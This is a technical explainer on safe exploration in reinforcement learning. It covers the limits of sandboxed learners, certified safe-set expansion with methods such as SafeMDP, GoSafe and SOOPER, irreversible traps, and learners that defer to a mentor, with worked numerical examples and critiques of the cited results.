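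Working out the loss requires knowing V_Ω, and a learner that stays in S can't estimate it from experience. To see why, suppose the most a learner can earn inside S is 0.5 per step. In the starting state, it can also take an action called "exit", which leaves S. There are two possible environments:

- In environment A, exiting pays 1 per step forever, starting with the exit step itself.
- In environment B, exiting leads to failure.

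The environments are otherwise identical. With γ = 0.99, staying inside returns at most 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, while exiting immediately in environment A returns 100. The loss from staying inside is therefore 50 in A and zero in B.

Now run the same learner in both environments with the same random numbers. Its choices depend only on what it has observed, and until it exits, it observes exactly the same things in both. It therefore exits in A if and only if it exits in B. Let p be the probability that it ever exits. In B, it fails with probability p. In A, it earns at most 100 in the runs where it exits and at most 50 in the others, so its expected shortfall is at least

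100 − [100p + 50(1 − p)] = (1 − p) × 50.

A learner that is certain never to fail in B has p = 0 and gives up the full 50 points in A. A learner allowed a 1% chance of failure still gives up at least 49.5 points. The shortfall may be larger, because the calculation assumes that every exit is immediate. A learner that always exits, but only after 100 steps, gives up about 32 points.

More experience inside S doesn't help the learner distinguish A from B. Suppose it begins with 90% confidence that it is in A. Everything it observes inside S is equally likely in A and B, so after a million steps its confidence is still 90%. Designers who accepted a 10% risk of failure could tell it to exit, but that decision would be based entirely on their initial judgement.

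The designers can, however, put an upper limit on the loss without leaving S. If the reward per step is at most 1, no policy can have a return above 100 at this discount, so the loss is at most 100 − V_S(s). In the example, this limit is 50. If the best policy inside the sandbox received a reward of 0.98 at every step, the limit would be 2, and the designers might decide that the unknown region wasn't worth exploring.

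*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell them apart. It has no safe option, so it has to guess. A learner in a sandbox can avoid failure by staying inside, but it then loses any higher reward available only outside.

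Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove a more general version. In each round, their learner picks an action and receives a noisy measurement of an unknown constraint. It starts with a set of actions known to be safe. Suppose that knowing the constraint exactly on this set would not show any other action to be safe, and that the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action by c per round. A learner that must satisfy the constraint in every round then has regret of at least cT over T rounds. With the numbers above, c is 0.5, so the regret is at least 500 points over 1,000 undiscounted steps.

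The argument weakens if the learner may fail occasionally. Sridharan and Yoo show that the problem is much easier when the constraint only has to hold on average over a long run, because the learner can try uncertain actions and learn from the result. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), a learner with no information linking one action to another finds the unsafe actions by trying them. The expected number of unsafe trials stays bounded however long the learner runs, but it may also discard some safe actions.

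A limit on the risk of each run also leaves room to explore if the system can restart after a failure. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of failure per run, and the fallback fails in 0.2% of runs. The learner can then exit in 0.8% of runs, so it first tries the exit after 125 runs on average. In environment A, it discovers the higher reward and exits in every later run. In environment B, it fails and never exits again. Each run stays within the risk limit, but over enough runs in B, a failure is almost certain.

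### Three different losses

A learner that never leaves the sandbox gives up some return. It also gains no direct knowledge of how the world behaves outside the sandbox, and no direct evidence of how far the sandbox could safely extend.

The learner never records a transition that starts outside S, so it has no data on the dynamics there. This may not matter for its current task. In the cliff grid with the goal in the top-right corner, the best route doesn't depend on what happens along the cliff edge. The missing data matters if the goal moves to the bottom-right corner, or if an unexpected disturbance pushes the system out of S and it has to act without experience.

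**Evidence about the boundary.** Knowing how a system moves is different from knowing where it is safe. A learner may model a car's motion perfectly without knowing where the wall is, and an engineer may know that a robot will be safe in the next room without knowing how well its wheels grip the carpet there.

Finding the boundary can also require more data. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) studies a learner that compares several options, each with an adjustable value, like a drug's dose, that becomes unsafe beyond an unknown threshold. The lower bound on the number of trials includes the usual term for showing that an option is inferior, plus another for finding its safety threshold.

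*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) points out that learning every safe action throughout the maximal safe set takes a great deal of data and is often unnecessary. In the cliff grid, a player looking for the shortest route to the bottom-right corner needs to know that the third row is safe, but a player heading for the top-right corner doesn't.

### What data from outside can recover

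In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) measured how the return improves when the designers can collect data everywhere. They used a simulator to sample every action in every state, between 10 and 20,000 times each. From these samples, they calculated a range for each transition probability and built a filter that would be safe for any probabilities within those ranges.

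With few samples, the ranges were wide, so the filter was too strict and the return was low. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty for any filter to meet the safety target. As the samples grew, the return approached that of a filter built with the exact probabilities, and the measured safety stayed above the target. A filter that treated its best estimates as exact often had a higher return with small samples, but it frequently missed the safety target.

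Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound the difference from the best safe policy. One part of the bound comes from imprecision in the calculated risk of failure, another from the difference between the learned and true probabilities, and a third from comparing the best policy with one that switches to a cautious policy after T steps. Switching later reduces the third part but lets errors in the learned probabilities add up for longer.

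As with the tests of the car's brakes, even this much data can't rule out a rare transition. The researchers therefore assume either that they know which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, a possible failure has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being absent from 1,375 samples.

A learner confined to S has no samples of the exit action, so a minimum probability doesn't help it. It needs an assumption that connects what happens inside S with what happens outside.

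### Assumptions that break the symmetry

Such an assumption is useful if it rules out either environment A or environment B once the learner has explored the sandbox. The simplest case is a short list of possible environments that differ inside S. For example, suppose the designers know that the exit is safe if a warning light inside the sandbox is green and unsafe if it is red. The learner can then look at the light to find out whether to leave. Sridharan and Yoo use such a condition for a finite set of actions. They require each pair of candidate constraints to differ by at least a fixed amount on some action already known to be safe.

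They also analyse linear constraints. Suppose a motor's temperature rise is proportional to its throttle and must not exceed 30 degrees. If 10% throttle heats it by 5 degrees, the learner can work out that 60% is the highest safe setting without trying it. With linear losses, this reduces regret from a multiple of T to roughly a multiple of √T.

Linearity alone is not enough, because a learner allowed only zero throttle never sees the motor heat up and can't estimate the slope. The theorem therefore requires an initial safe set that contains every available action up to some size b. The regret bound is proportional to d/b, where d is the number of action dimensions, so halving the known safe range doubles the bound.

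*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption about transitions: the next-state probabilities are linear in a list of known features, φ(s, a), of each state-action pair. Suppose an untried action in a state outside S has features exactly halfway between those of two actions the learner has tried inside S. Its next-state probabilities are then the average of theirs. If both of those actions always lead to states in S, the untried action does too, and the designers can add the outside state to the sandbox.

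In practice, the learner has to estimate these probabilities from limited data. The method estimates the probability of remaining safe and subtracts a margin proportional to

σ(s, a) = √(φ(s, a)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(s, a)),

where V is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the recorded transitions. If the features have length 1 and the learner has tried the action n times, σ is at most 1/√(n + 1), so 9,999 trials reduce it to 0.01 or less. But if an action's features are at right angles to everything in the data, σ stays at 1 and the estimate stays at zero, however long the learner runs. An exit action with a feature of its own is in this position, so the method never certifies it.

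The guarantee is also weaker than permanent safety. It covers a fixed number of steps, allows a small probability of leaving the set, and holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

Smoothness assumptions limit how quickly outcomes can change from one state to the next, but they let a learner extend its knowledge only over short distances. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study the case where everything unknown is far away. In each of T rounds, their learner either abstains, which gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing, or commits to an existing policy. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance from a familiar situation.

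If every situation is at distance T, committing may yield a reward of 1 each time, or it may yield 1 − LT. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commitment can lose 999 points, while never committing can forgo 1,000 in total. No algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The learner would need situations at intermediate distances, where it could test the policy at less risk, or a mentor who already knew which reward committing would yield.

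All these assumptions have to come from outside the sandbox. Data from inside may show that an assumption is wrong, for instance if the motor's temperature doesn't rise in proportion to throttle even at low settings. But a motor that heats proportionally up to 10% throttle and then overheats at 11% produces the same data inside the sandbox as one that stays proportional up to 60%.

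## Enlarging the safe set without a violation

Learners usually assume smoothness, meaning that nearby states have similar safety margins, to link states outside the sandbox to what they observe inside it. A learner can then measure the margin near the edge of its sandbox, work out how far the safe area must extend, and add those states before visiting them.

### One step outwards

Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, and let failure mean a margin below a threshold h. Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity with constant L. If the margin at a state s′ is at least l(s′), then every state s that satisfies

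l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

is safe.

For example, a rover measures a margin of 2.5 at the frontier of its sandbox. The threshold is 0 and the margin changes by at most 1 per metre, so if the reading is exact, every state within 2.5 metres is safe. The rover can drive 2 metres out and measure again. If the margin is still 2.5, the certified area now reaches 4.5 metres beyond the old frontier. If the margin has dropped to 0.5, the area still reaches only 2.5 metres. If the first reading could be wrong by 0.3, it would certify only the states within 2.2 metres.

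Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) prove by induction in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that this process can continue safely. The initial sandbox is safe by assumption, and if every state certified so far is safe and the lower limits are correct, the inequality shows that each newly certified state is safe too. The limits come from noisy data, but with probability at least 1 − δ they are correct for all states and all steps at once. The chance of failure is therefore at most δ, however long the learner explores.

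The expansion slows down near the failure set. Suppose the margin actually falls by 0.5 per metre, so that failure begins 5 metres out. The first measurement certifies 2.5 metres, and the margin there is 1.25. The second adds 1.25 metres and the third adds 0.625. The learner approaches the true edge without crossing it. If it has to allow for an error of 0.1 in every margin, it can't get past 4.8 metres.

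### SafeMDP

A rover also has to be able to drive to a safe state, and should be able to get back. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine these requirements in an algorithm called SafeMDP. It assumes that the learner knows exactly where each action leads but doesn't know the safety margins. Starting from a safe set S, it defines three operators, each of which produces a set of states:

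- The **safe** operator gives the states that smoothness certifies from S, when the learner knows the margins in S to within a tolerance ε.
- The **reachable** operator gives the states that the learner can enter from S in one move.
- The **returnable** operator gives the states from which the learner can get back to S, in any number of moves, through certified states only.

One round of expansion adds the states that appear in all three sets. Repeating this from the initial set S₀ until nothing changes gives a final set R_ε. Turchetta and colleagues argue that no algorithm can certify more than R_ε at tolerance ε without visiting unsafe states.

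SafeMDP approaches this set by taking measurements. It models the margins with a Gaussian process, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each state. In each round, it updates the certified set using the lower limits, then uses the upper limits to find "expanders", which are certified states where a favourable measurement could certify a new state. It picks the expander with the widest gap between its limits, goes there by the shortest certified path and takes a measurement. It stops when no expanders remain or all their gaps are at most ε.

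The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never enters an unsafe state and its certified set contains all of R_ε after a finite number of measurements. The set also contains nothing outside R₀, the set that perfect measurements would give. The bound on the number of measurements grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε at least quadruples the bound.

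"Everything safely reachable" here means everything that the learner can certify one step at a time, which can exclude places that are safe. Suppose the rover's map has cells 1 metre wide and L is 1 per metre. The rover then needs a margin of at least 1 to certify the next cell. A corridor with a margin of 0.8 throughout is safe, but the rover can certify at most the corridor's first cell, even with perfect measurements.

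Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into 1-metre cells. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a stricter limit of 25 degrees. One corner of the area contained a hill too steep to climb, and another contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version with the return condition but no safety condition drove across the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. A version that ignored expanders was safe but explored only a small part of the area.

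The experiment supports the design more than it supports the theorem. The theorem requires confidence limits set √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, where β is at least 300γ log³(t/δ) after t measurements and γ is the most information that t measurements could provide. With δ = 0.01, t = 100 and γ = 1, this is more than 480 standard deviations. The experiment used β = 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. Under the model, a move that barely passes this test has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. The experiment also certified moves directly from the Gaussian process and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders.

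### Safe regions that the evidence can't reach

Suppose the best place to collect rock samples lies beyond a belt of unsafe slopes. The margin drops below the threshold in the belt, so SafeMDP stops expanding its safe set at the near edge. If every route crosses the belt, no safe policy can reach the site, so the learner loses nothing compared with the best policy that never fails.

A policy could drive into the crater and stay there without ever failing, and it might earn more reward by doing so. SafeMDP rules out entering the crater to keep the rest of the map accessible.

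An unsafe region can also stop an algorithm from certifying a safe point that the system could reach directly. This happens when engineers tune a controller by trying different settings. SafeOpt, the algorithm that SafeMDP extends, treats each combination of settings as a point and certifies new points from nearby ones. A robot may balance well with a gain of 1 or 3 but fall over with a gain of 2. The engineers can switch straight from 1 to 3, but SafeOpt can't certify 3 because it would first have to certify the gains in between, including 2. It therefore misses any extra reward that the robot could have safely earned with a gain of 3.

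Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, prove that standard Gaussian-process methods can certify only points near their measurements as safe. Far from the data, the model falls back on its initial guess, usually a margin of zero with wide uncertainty, so with a threshold of 0 the estimated probability of safety is only about 50%. In their example, with ten measurements and a required confidence of 97.7%, the method can't certify any point more than about 0.56 units from the nearest measurement. The second safe region was more than 0.7 units away, so the method could never find it.

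A bad controller doesn't make a robot fail immediately, so *GoSafe* can get past this limit by watching each trial and stepping in. It first runs SafeOpt in the known region, then learns the states from which its known controllers can keep the robot safe. Finally, it tries controllers from anywhere in the search space and switches to a known one if the robot reaches the edge of those states.

The robot must therefore be able to monitor its state and switch in time. Finding the best controller also requires that its path stay within the states where a known controller could take over. Otherwise, the algorithm stops every trial of that controller and never establishes that it was safe.

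In a test on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, the algorithm spent 20 trials in the initial region and 100 learning where its backups worked. It then searched globally and had to stop most of those trials early. It found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A method that allowed failures found similarly good controllers after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but it failed 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second.

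Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) point out in *GoSafeOpt* that this approach needs a grid over the robot's states, which is already difficult in more than three dimensions. Their version avoids the grid. A controller that completes a run safely would also have been safe starting from any state along the way, so it can serve as a backup for every state it visited. They tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm.

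This method requires two more assumptions. The first is a known limit on how far the robot can move between measurements. If the arm can move 2 centimetres between readings, the backup has to be safe from everywhere within 2 centimetres of the last measured position. The second is that safety depends on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, rather than a running total. If a motor can tolerate 10 units of wear per run, and a trial causes 6 units and the backup then causes another 6, the run exceeds the limit even though each would have been acceptable alone.

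Li and colleagues avoid intervention by using data from a related task, such as a simulation or an earlier machine of the same type. If the two tasks have similar safety margins, the old data can be used to certify a distant region on the new machine. The guarantee depends on the model of how the tasks are related. If the old machine was safe at a gain of 3 and the new one isn't, its first trial at that gain could fail.

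*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) accepts more risk. It can search separate regions because it judges safety by an upper limit on the safety margin instead of a lower one. The justification is that in many applications a fair share of random choices would be safe anyway. Its proposition guarantees a chosen probability of safety at each step, but under the formula, the limit is above the model's best estimate only if that probability is below 50%. This may be acceptable for experiments where failures do little harm, but not where a single failure would be a disaster.

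### Starting from a safe policy

SafeMDP requires designers to know where every action leads. Designers who don't know this may still have a policy they trust to be safe. DOPE, an algorithm for problems with a small number of states, assumes a baseline policy whose expected cost is known to be strictly below the budget. If the budget is 1 and the baseline's expected cost is 0.6, the learner can use the difference of 0.4 to try other policies while its model is still poor. A baseline with an expected cost of exactly 1 would leave no room for this.

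A later algorithm, ActSafe (2025), first explores without regard to reward to enlarge the set of policies it can certify, then looks for one with high reward. Wendl and colleagues point out that its guarantee therefore covers the reward of the final policy but not the reward during exploration. If exploration takes 300 episodes, the learner could receive no reward in any of them.

SOOPER (January 2026) enlarges the safe set while it learns the task. It starts with a fallback policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and a set of plausible models of the real system. The fallback must keep the expected cost within the budget under every model.

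**The switching rule.** At each step t, SOOPER adds up the discounted cost so far, C, and estimates Q, the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback. The estimate includes a surcharge for the model's uncertainty. With a budget of d, the task policy's action goes ahead only if

C + γᵗQ < d.

Otherwise, the fallback takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose d = 1, γ = 0.99 and the system has accumulated a cost of 0.3 by step 50, when γᵗ is about 0.605. An action with Q = 0.9 would bring the total to about 0.84, which is below d, so it is allowed. An action with Q = 1.2 would bring the total to about 1.03, which exceeds d, so the fallback takes over. Keeping a running total handles the wear problem that *GoSafeOpt* had to exclude.

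The first theorem is the one described earlier, which keeps expected cost within the budget in every training episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Its proof considers when the fallback takes over:

- If it takes over at the first step, the expected cost is within the budget by assumption.
- If it takes over later, the previous action passed the check. The check had already counted the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback, and this is what the system does.
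- If it never takes over, every action passed the check, so the accumulated cost stayed below the budget throughout.

The proof holds for any task policy, as with the safety filters described earlier. But Q is an average over random outcomes, so an unlucky run can still exceed the budget after the fallback takes over.

**Learning to avoid the fallback.** SOOPER trains the task policy in its learned model, where unsafe actions do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the task policy receives a cautious estimate of the return the fallback would earn from there. If the fallback would earn 20 and the task policy could safely earn 35 by continuing, training favors continuing. SAILR also ends the run at an intervention but applies a fixed penalty chosen by the designers. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending SOOPER's simulated runs early, costs stayed high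 in two of the tasks.

The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which enlarges the set of permitted policies. Suppose the rejected action's Q of 1.2 was an expected cost of 0.8 plus 0.4 added for model uncertainty. If new data halve that uncertainty, Q drops to 1.0. The total is then about 0.91, and the action is permitted.

The second theorem limits the regret over N episodes, compared with the best policy that meets the budget, to a multiple of

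Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ is the most information that the learner's data could provide about the system. If Γ were constant, a hundred times as many episodes would reduce the average regret per episode by a factor of ten. In reality, Γ grows with N. If it grew as fast as N^(1/7), the whole bound would grow in proportion to N, and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement. The result is therefore useful only for systems smooth enough to keep Γ growing more slowly than that.

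Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the fallback had learned on a slightly different version of the system. In the race car task, for example, the fallback's training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground. SOOPER kept the average cost within the budget throughout training on every task. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the budget, including SAILR. They estimated each average from 128 runs, which is an appropriate test of a guarantee about expected cost but provides little evidence about rare accidents.

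Another test compared two kinds of fallback on a navigation task. The learner had to reach a target half the usual size, and had a policy trained on the larger target. Learning was fastest when this policy was both the starting point and the fallback. Starting from the same policy with simple braking as the fallback was also safe, but slower. Learners that started from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they had. Starting from a competent policy helped the learner earn reward, even though the safety proof doesn't require starting from one.

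The last test used a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. The fallback came from a simple simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and kept the average cost within the budget throughout.

The car may still have touched a tyre. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed. A touch at 0.5 metres per second therefore has a sixteenth of the cost of a crash at 2 metres per second, and a few light touches could fit within the budget. Ruling out all contact would require a different kind of guarantee, and Wendl and colleagues list high-probability limits on particular states as future work.

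### Do the assumptions hold?

**A known Lipschitz constant.** Setting L too high slows the learner's expansion, and setting it too low invalidates the safety proof. Suppose the margin can fall by 1 per metre but the designers set L to 0.5. The rover with a margin of 2.5 would then certify points up to 5 metres away as safe, although failure could begin just beyond 2.5 metres.

Data can show that L is too low. For example, two measurements 1 metre apart that differ by 0.8 rule out an L of 0.5. But data can't show that L is high enough, for the same reason as in the example of the two environments, so the designers need outside knowledge, such as a physical limit on how quickly the ground can change.

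**Bounded complexity.** SafeMDP, GoSafe and SOOPER also assume a bound on the unknown function's complexity, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from the Gaussian process's similarity measure. The width of the confidence limits depends on this bound, and a value that is too small makes them too narrow. Unlike a maximum slope, the norm has no simple physical meaning. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* notes that it is still unclear how to obtain the norm reliably, and proposes estimating it from data with a statistical guarantee.

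Murali and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, does not need this assumption. It keeps SafeMDP's conditions for safety, reachability and return, but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a radius λ. The true margin differs from this average by at most Lλ plus a noise term, so the safety proof needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit on the noise, but no norm.

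Collecting more measurements shrinks the noise term but not Lλ, so some error always remains. The same limit applies to the estimated rewards. Under the theorem, the final policy can fall short of the best safe return by up to 2b/(1 − γ), where b must be larger than Lλ. The experiments used L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, so the permitted shortfall is more than 16, compared with a maximum possible return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

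The new method is also much faster. A new measurement changes only the averages nearby, so the time per update stays constant. With a Gaussian process, ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long to process. On Martian terrain data, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, while an earlier Gaussian-process method took 10.73. CoLSafe-MDP had no violations and its final policy earned a mean reward of 0.981, while the earlier method had one violation and earned 0.567. However, CoLSafe-MDP needs more measurements, which matters if a real rover has to drive to each one.

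The paper reports 1,979 certified safe states for the new method and 674 for the old one. The first figure can't be right as it stands, because the map was a 40 by 40 grid with only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. The paper also reuses the constant of 0.08 from an artificial test without showing that the Martian slopes change this slowly, so the absence of violations doesn't confirm that the theorem applied.

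**Calibrated uncertainty.** The proofs require the true function to lie within the model's confidence limits at every time and state. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) removes this requirement from the safety argument. It certifies new settings using only the measurements, a Lipschitz constant L and a hard limit on measurement error. It uses the confidence limits only to decide what to try next, so badly calibrated limits could waste trials but not cause a failure. For example, if values of at least 0 are safe, a reading of 2.5 with an error of at most 0.5 and L = 1 certifies every setting within a distance of 2 of the measured one.

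Murali and colleagues cite *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) as an alternative that needs weaker assumptions about smoothness and noise. Its safety theorem applies to each iteration separately, so the risks can add up over a long search.

SOOPER relies on calibration more heavily, because its uncertainty surcharge has to cover every way in which the learned model could mislead the fallback's cost estimate. The theorem sets the surcharge at λ times the model's uncertainty, with

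λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ.

Here n is the number of state dimensions, σ is the size of the random noise, β is the width of the confidence limits in standard deviations, and C is an upper bound on the cost per step. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would add almost 6 to the estimated cost. With a budget of 1, the fallback would keep taking over almost immediately until the model became extremely accurate.

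In the experiments, SOOPER replaced the assumed models with an ensemble of neural networks trained to predict the same thing, and treated their disagreement as the uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in practice. In the cart-pole task, they varied the surcharge directly and found that larger values kept the cost within budget more consistently.

But no theorem guarantees that the networks disagree wherever they are wrong. If all of them learned from data on a dry track, they may all predict that the car will grip on a wet patch. The penalty for disagreement is then small, and the switching rule may let the car enter the patch too fast for the fallback to recover. Recalibration can correct the error estimates on data like those already collected, but not on a surface the car has never driven on.

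The proof of the switching rule would still hold if the ensemble's limits contained the true system. Without evidence for that, δ is unknown, and the claim that the expected cost stays within budget is an experimental finding about the tasks tested rather than a guarantee. The regret theorem also lacks support without that evidence. A fallback that is safe for independent reasons still helps, but by the time the rule switches to it, the system may already be in a state where the fallback can't keep the cost down.

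SOOPER learns in episodes and resets the system to a new initial state after each one. The fallback has to limit the cost, but it doesn't have to bring the system back. Suppose a rover can drive safely into a crater and park there at no further cost. The switching rule would allow this, and in a simulator the next episode would begin outside the crater. On Mars, the rover would stay in the crater, and the regret theorem would no longer apply because there would be no further episodes. SafeMDP's return condition rules out entering the crater, but this works only because the outcome of every action is known in advance. Wendl and colleagues describe learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

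## Irreversible mistakes and learning from a mentor

A learner without SafeMDP's advance knowledge may not be able to tell a crater from a shortcut until it drives in. Driving into the crater is a trap, an action after which no policy can recover the return that was possible before.

### Why an ambitious learner tries everything

Because low regret counts every earlier mistake, designers might instead require only that the learner eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weaker goal can be fatal.

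They study very general environments. The next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, no situation has to occur twice, and nothing resets. The only restriction is that a computer program could calculate the probabilities. Let V*(h) be the best expected return after history h and V^π(h) the return of the learner's policy π, both scaled so that the maximum reward at every step gives 1. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

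V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero. Both versions compare the two policies from the same history, so a rover at the bottom of the crater can still qualify, because the best policy would be stuck there too.

To see why this goal is dangerous, suppose a robot has pressed a red switch five times and gained nothing. A second environment behaves identically until the sixth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. If the robot never presses the switch again, its experience is the same in both environments. But in the second one it could always get a return of 1 by pressing, so the gap between its return and the best possible return never closes. To meet the goal, the robot must therefore press a sixth time, and the same argument then applies to the seventh. Cohen, Catt and Hutter extend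 this argument to show that the learner must try every computable policy infinitely often, for any fixed number of steps, from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

The argument requires the "No Heaven" assumption that the learner's return in the real environment doesn't approach the maximum of 1. A robot that was already receiving almost the maximum reward forever would lose almost nothing by ignoring the switch.

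If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 presses is about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. Under the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that no recurring situation still gives the learner a fixed chance of causing it within a fixed number of steps. When the event is the learner's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call inaccessibility "incapacitation", because a robot that can no longer reach anything dangerous has probably lost most of its ability to act. For weakly asymptotically optimal learners, the event may also remain possible on increasingly rare occasions.

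### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only learners that are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, so it doesn't imply that every capable learner destroys itself. It also gives no time scale. It doesn't apply to a learner behind a safety filter, which competes only with policies that never fail, or to a learner whose designers can rule out the second environment in advance.

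Bayes-optimal learners, which maximise expected return under their initial beliefs, aren't asymptotically optimal either, and may stop exploring. In one example from the paper, the first of two actions always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 25% chance that it gives 1 from the beginning and a 50% chance that it never does. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the first step raises the expected return from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the learner tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to about 1%. Trying it again then has an expected return of at most 0.455, so the learner does better by no longer trying it.

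A learner that declines to try again may give up a large reward, but this seems reasonable if the next try could be fatal. However, its safety depends on its initial beliefs, so if it starts out confident that a trap is a shortcut, it will enter the trap.

### Handing exploration to someone else

A mentor is a trusted person or policy that the learner can ask to choose an action. In the earlier example with an exit from the sandbox, no amount of experience inside could show whether leaving was safe. A mentor who knows that leaving is safe can show this by leaving once while the learner watches. The designers then don't need a map of the safe set, because the learner can build its own from the mentor's actions and what it infers from them. A mentor can also show the learner where the reward is, which a fallback built only to prevent failure usually can't.

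A learner that always asks its mentor what to do is as safe as the mentor, but it never becomes independent or outperforms the mentor. The aim is therefore for the learner to ask less and less often while earning at least as much reward as the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues built a learner of this kind, called Mentee. It explores only by giving the mentor control, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it gives the mentor control falls to zero. By then it can predict how much reward it would get by following the mentor, so it would detect if it were doing worse than that.

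In a 2020 experiment, learners moved around a 10 by 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. One learner, Mentee, could ask for help from a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps.

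Only Mentee's exploration is safe, though. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still enter a trap that it wrongly judged harmless. Preventing this requires a rule for when the learner may act alone, and work on such rules consists mostly of proofs rather than experiments.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives such a rule for environments with finitely many states and actions. Kosoy points out that most regret guarantees either assume there are no traps or divide time into episodes and don't count the effects of traps entered in earlier ones. Learning algorithms designed for the episodic setting eventually enter every trap they encounter.

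The mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, must be "ε-sane". This means that in every state:

- the mentor never takes an action that reduces the best achievable long-run return;
- the mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

A sane mentor can still perform very badly. If a machine has ten safe buttons and only one is profitable, a mentor who presses buttons at random is sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always asked this mentor would miss most of the reward.

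The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. At regular intervals it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, and if the true hypothesis is on the list, the action can't be a trap, because a sane mentor never takes an action that is. Otherwise the learner asks the mentor, whose answer is informative because the hypotheses predict different answers. The learner also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, which carries a small risk of dropping the true one.

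The effective horizon, T = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter at the given discount. Kosoy proves that regret, compared with the best possible policy from the beginning, grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), and that the number of questions grows like T^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound rises by a factor of 1,000 and the number of questions by a factor of 10.

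With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the factor in front of T^(3/4) is at least 75, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. With a factor of 75, the bound exceeds the largest possible return until the horizon reaches about 32 million steps. The designers also have to know the discount in advance, because the learner's settings depend on it.

Kosoy had earlier posted a version of the result on the AI Alignment Forum, where a reader objected that it seemed to apply only to ergodic environments. The proof assumes that every state can be reached from the starting state, but ergodicity would also require a way back. The rover's crater satisfies the assumption even though the rover can't get out, so the theorem isn't limited to ergodic environments.

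MIRI describes two extensions. In one, which requires further assumptions, the learner also avoids states in which something has corrupted its reward or the mentor's advice. In the other, the learner can prevent catastrophes that the mentor couldn't prevent alone.

### The pessimistic agent

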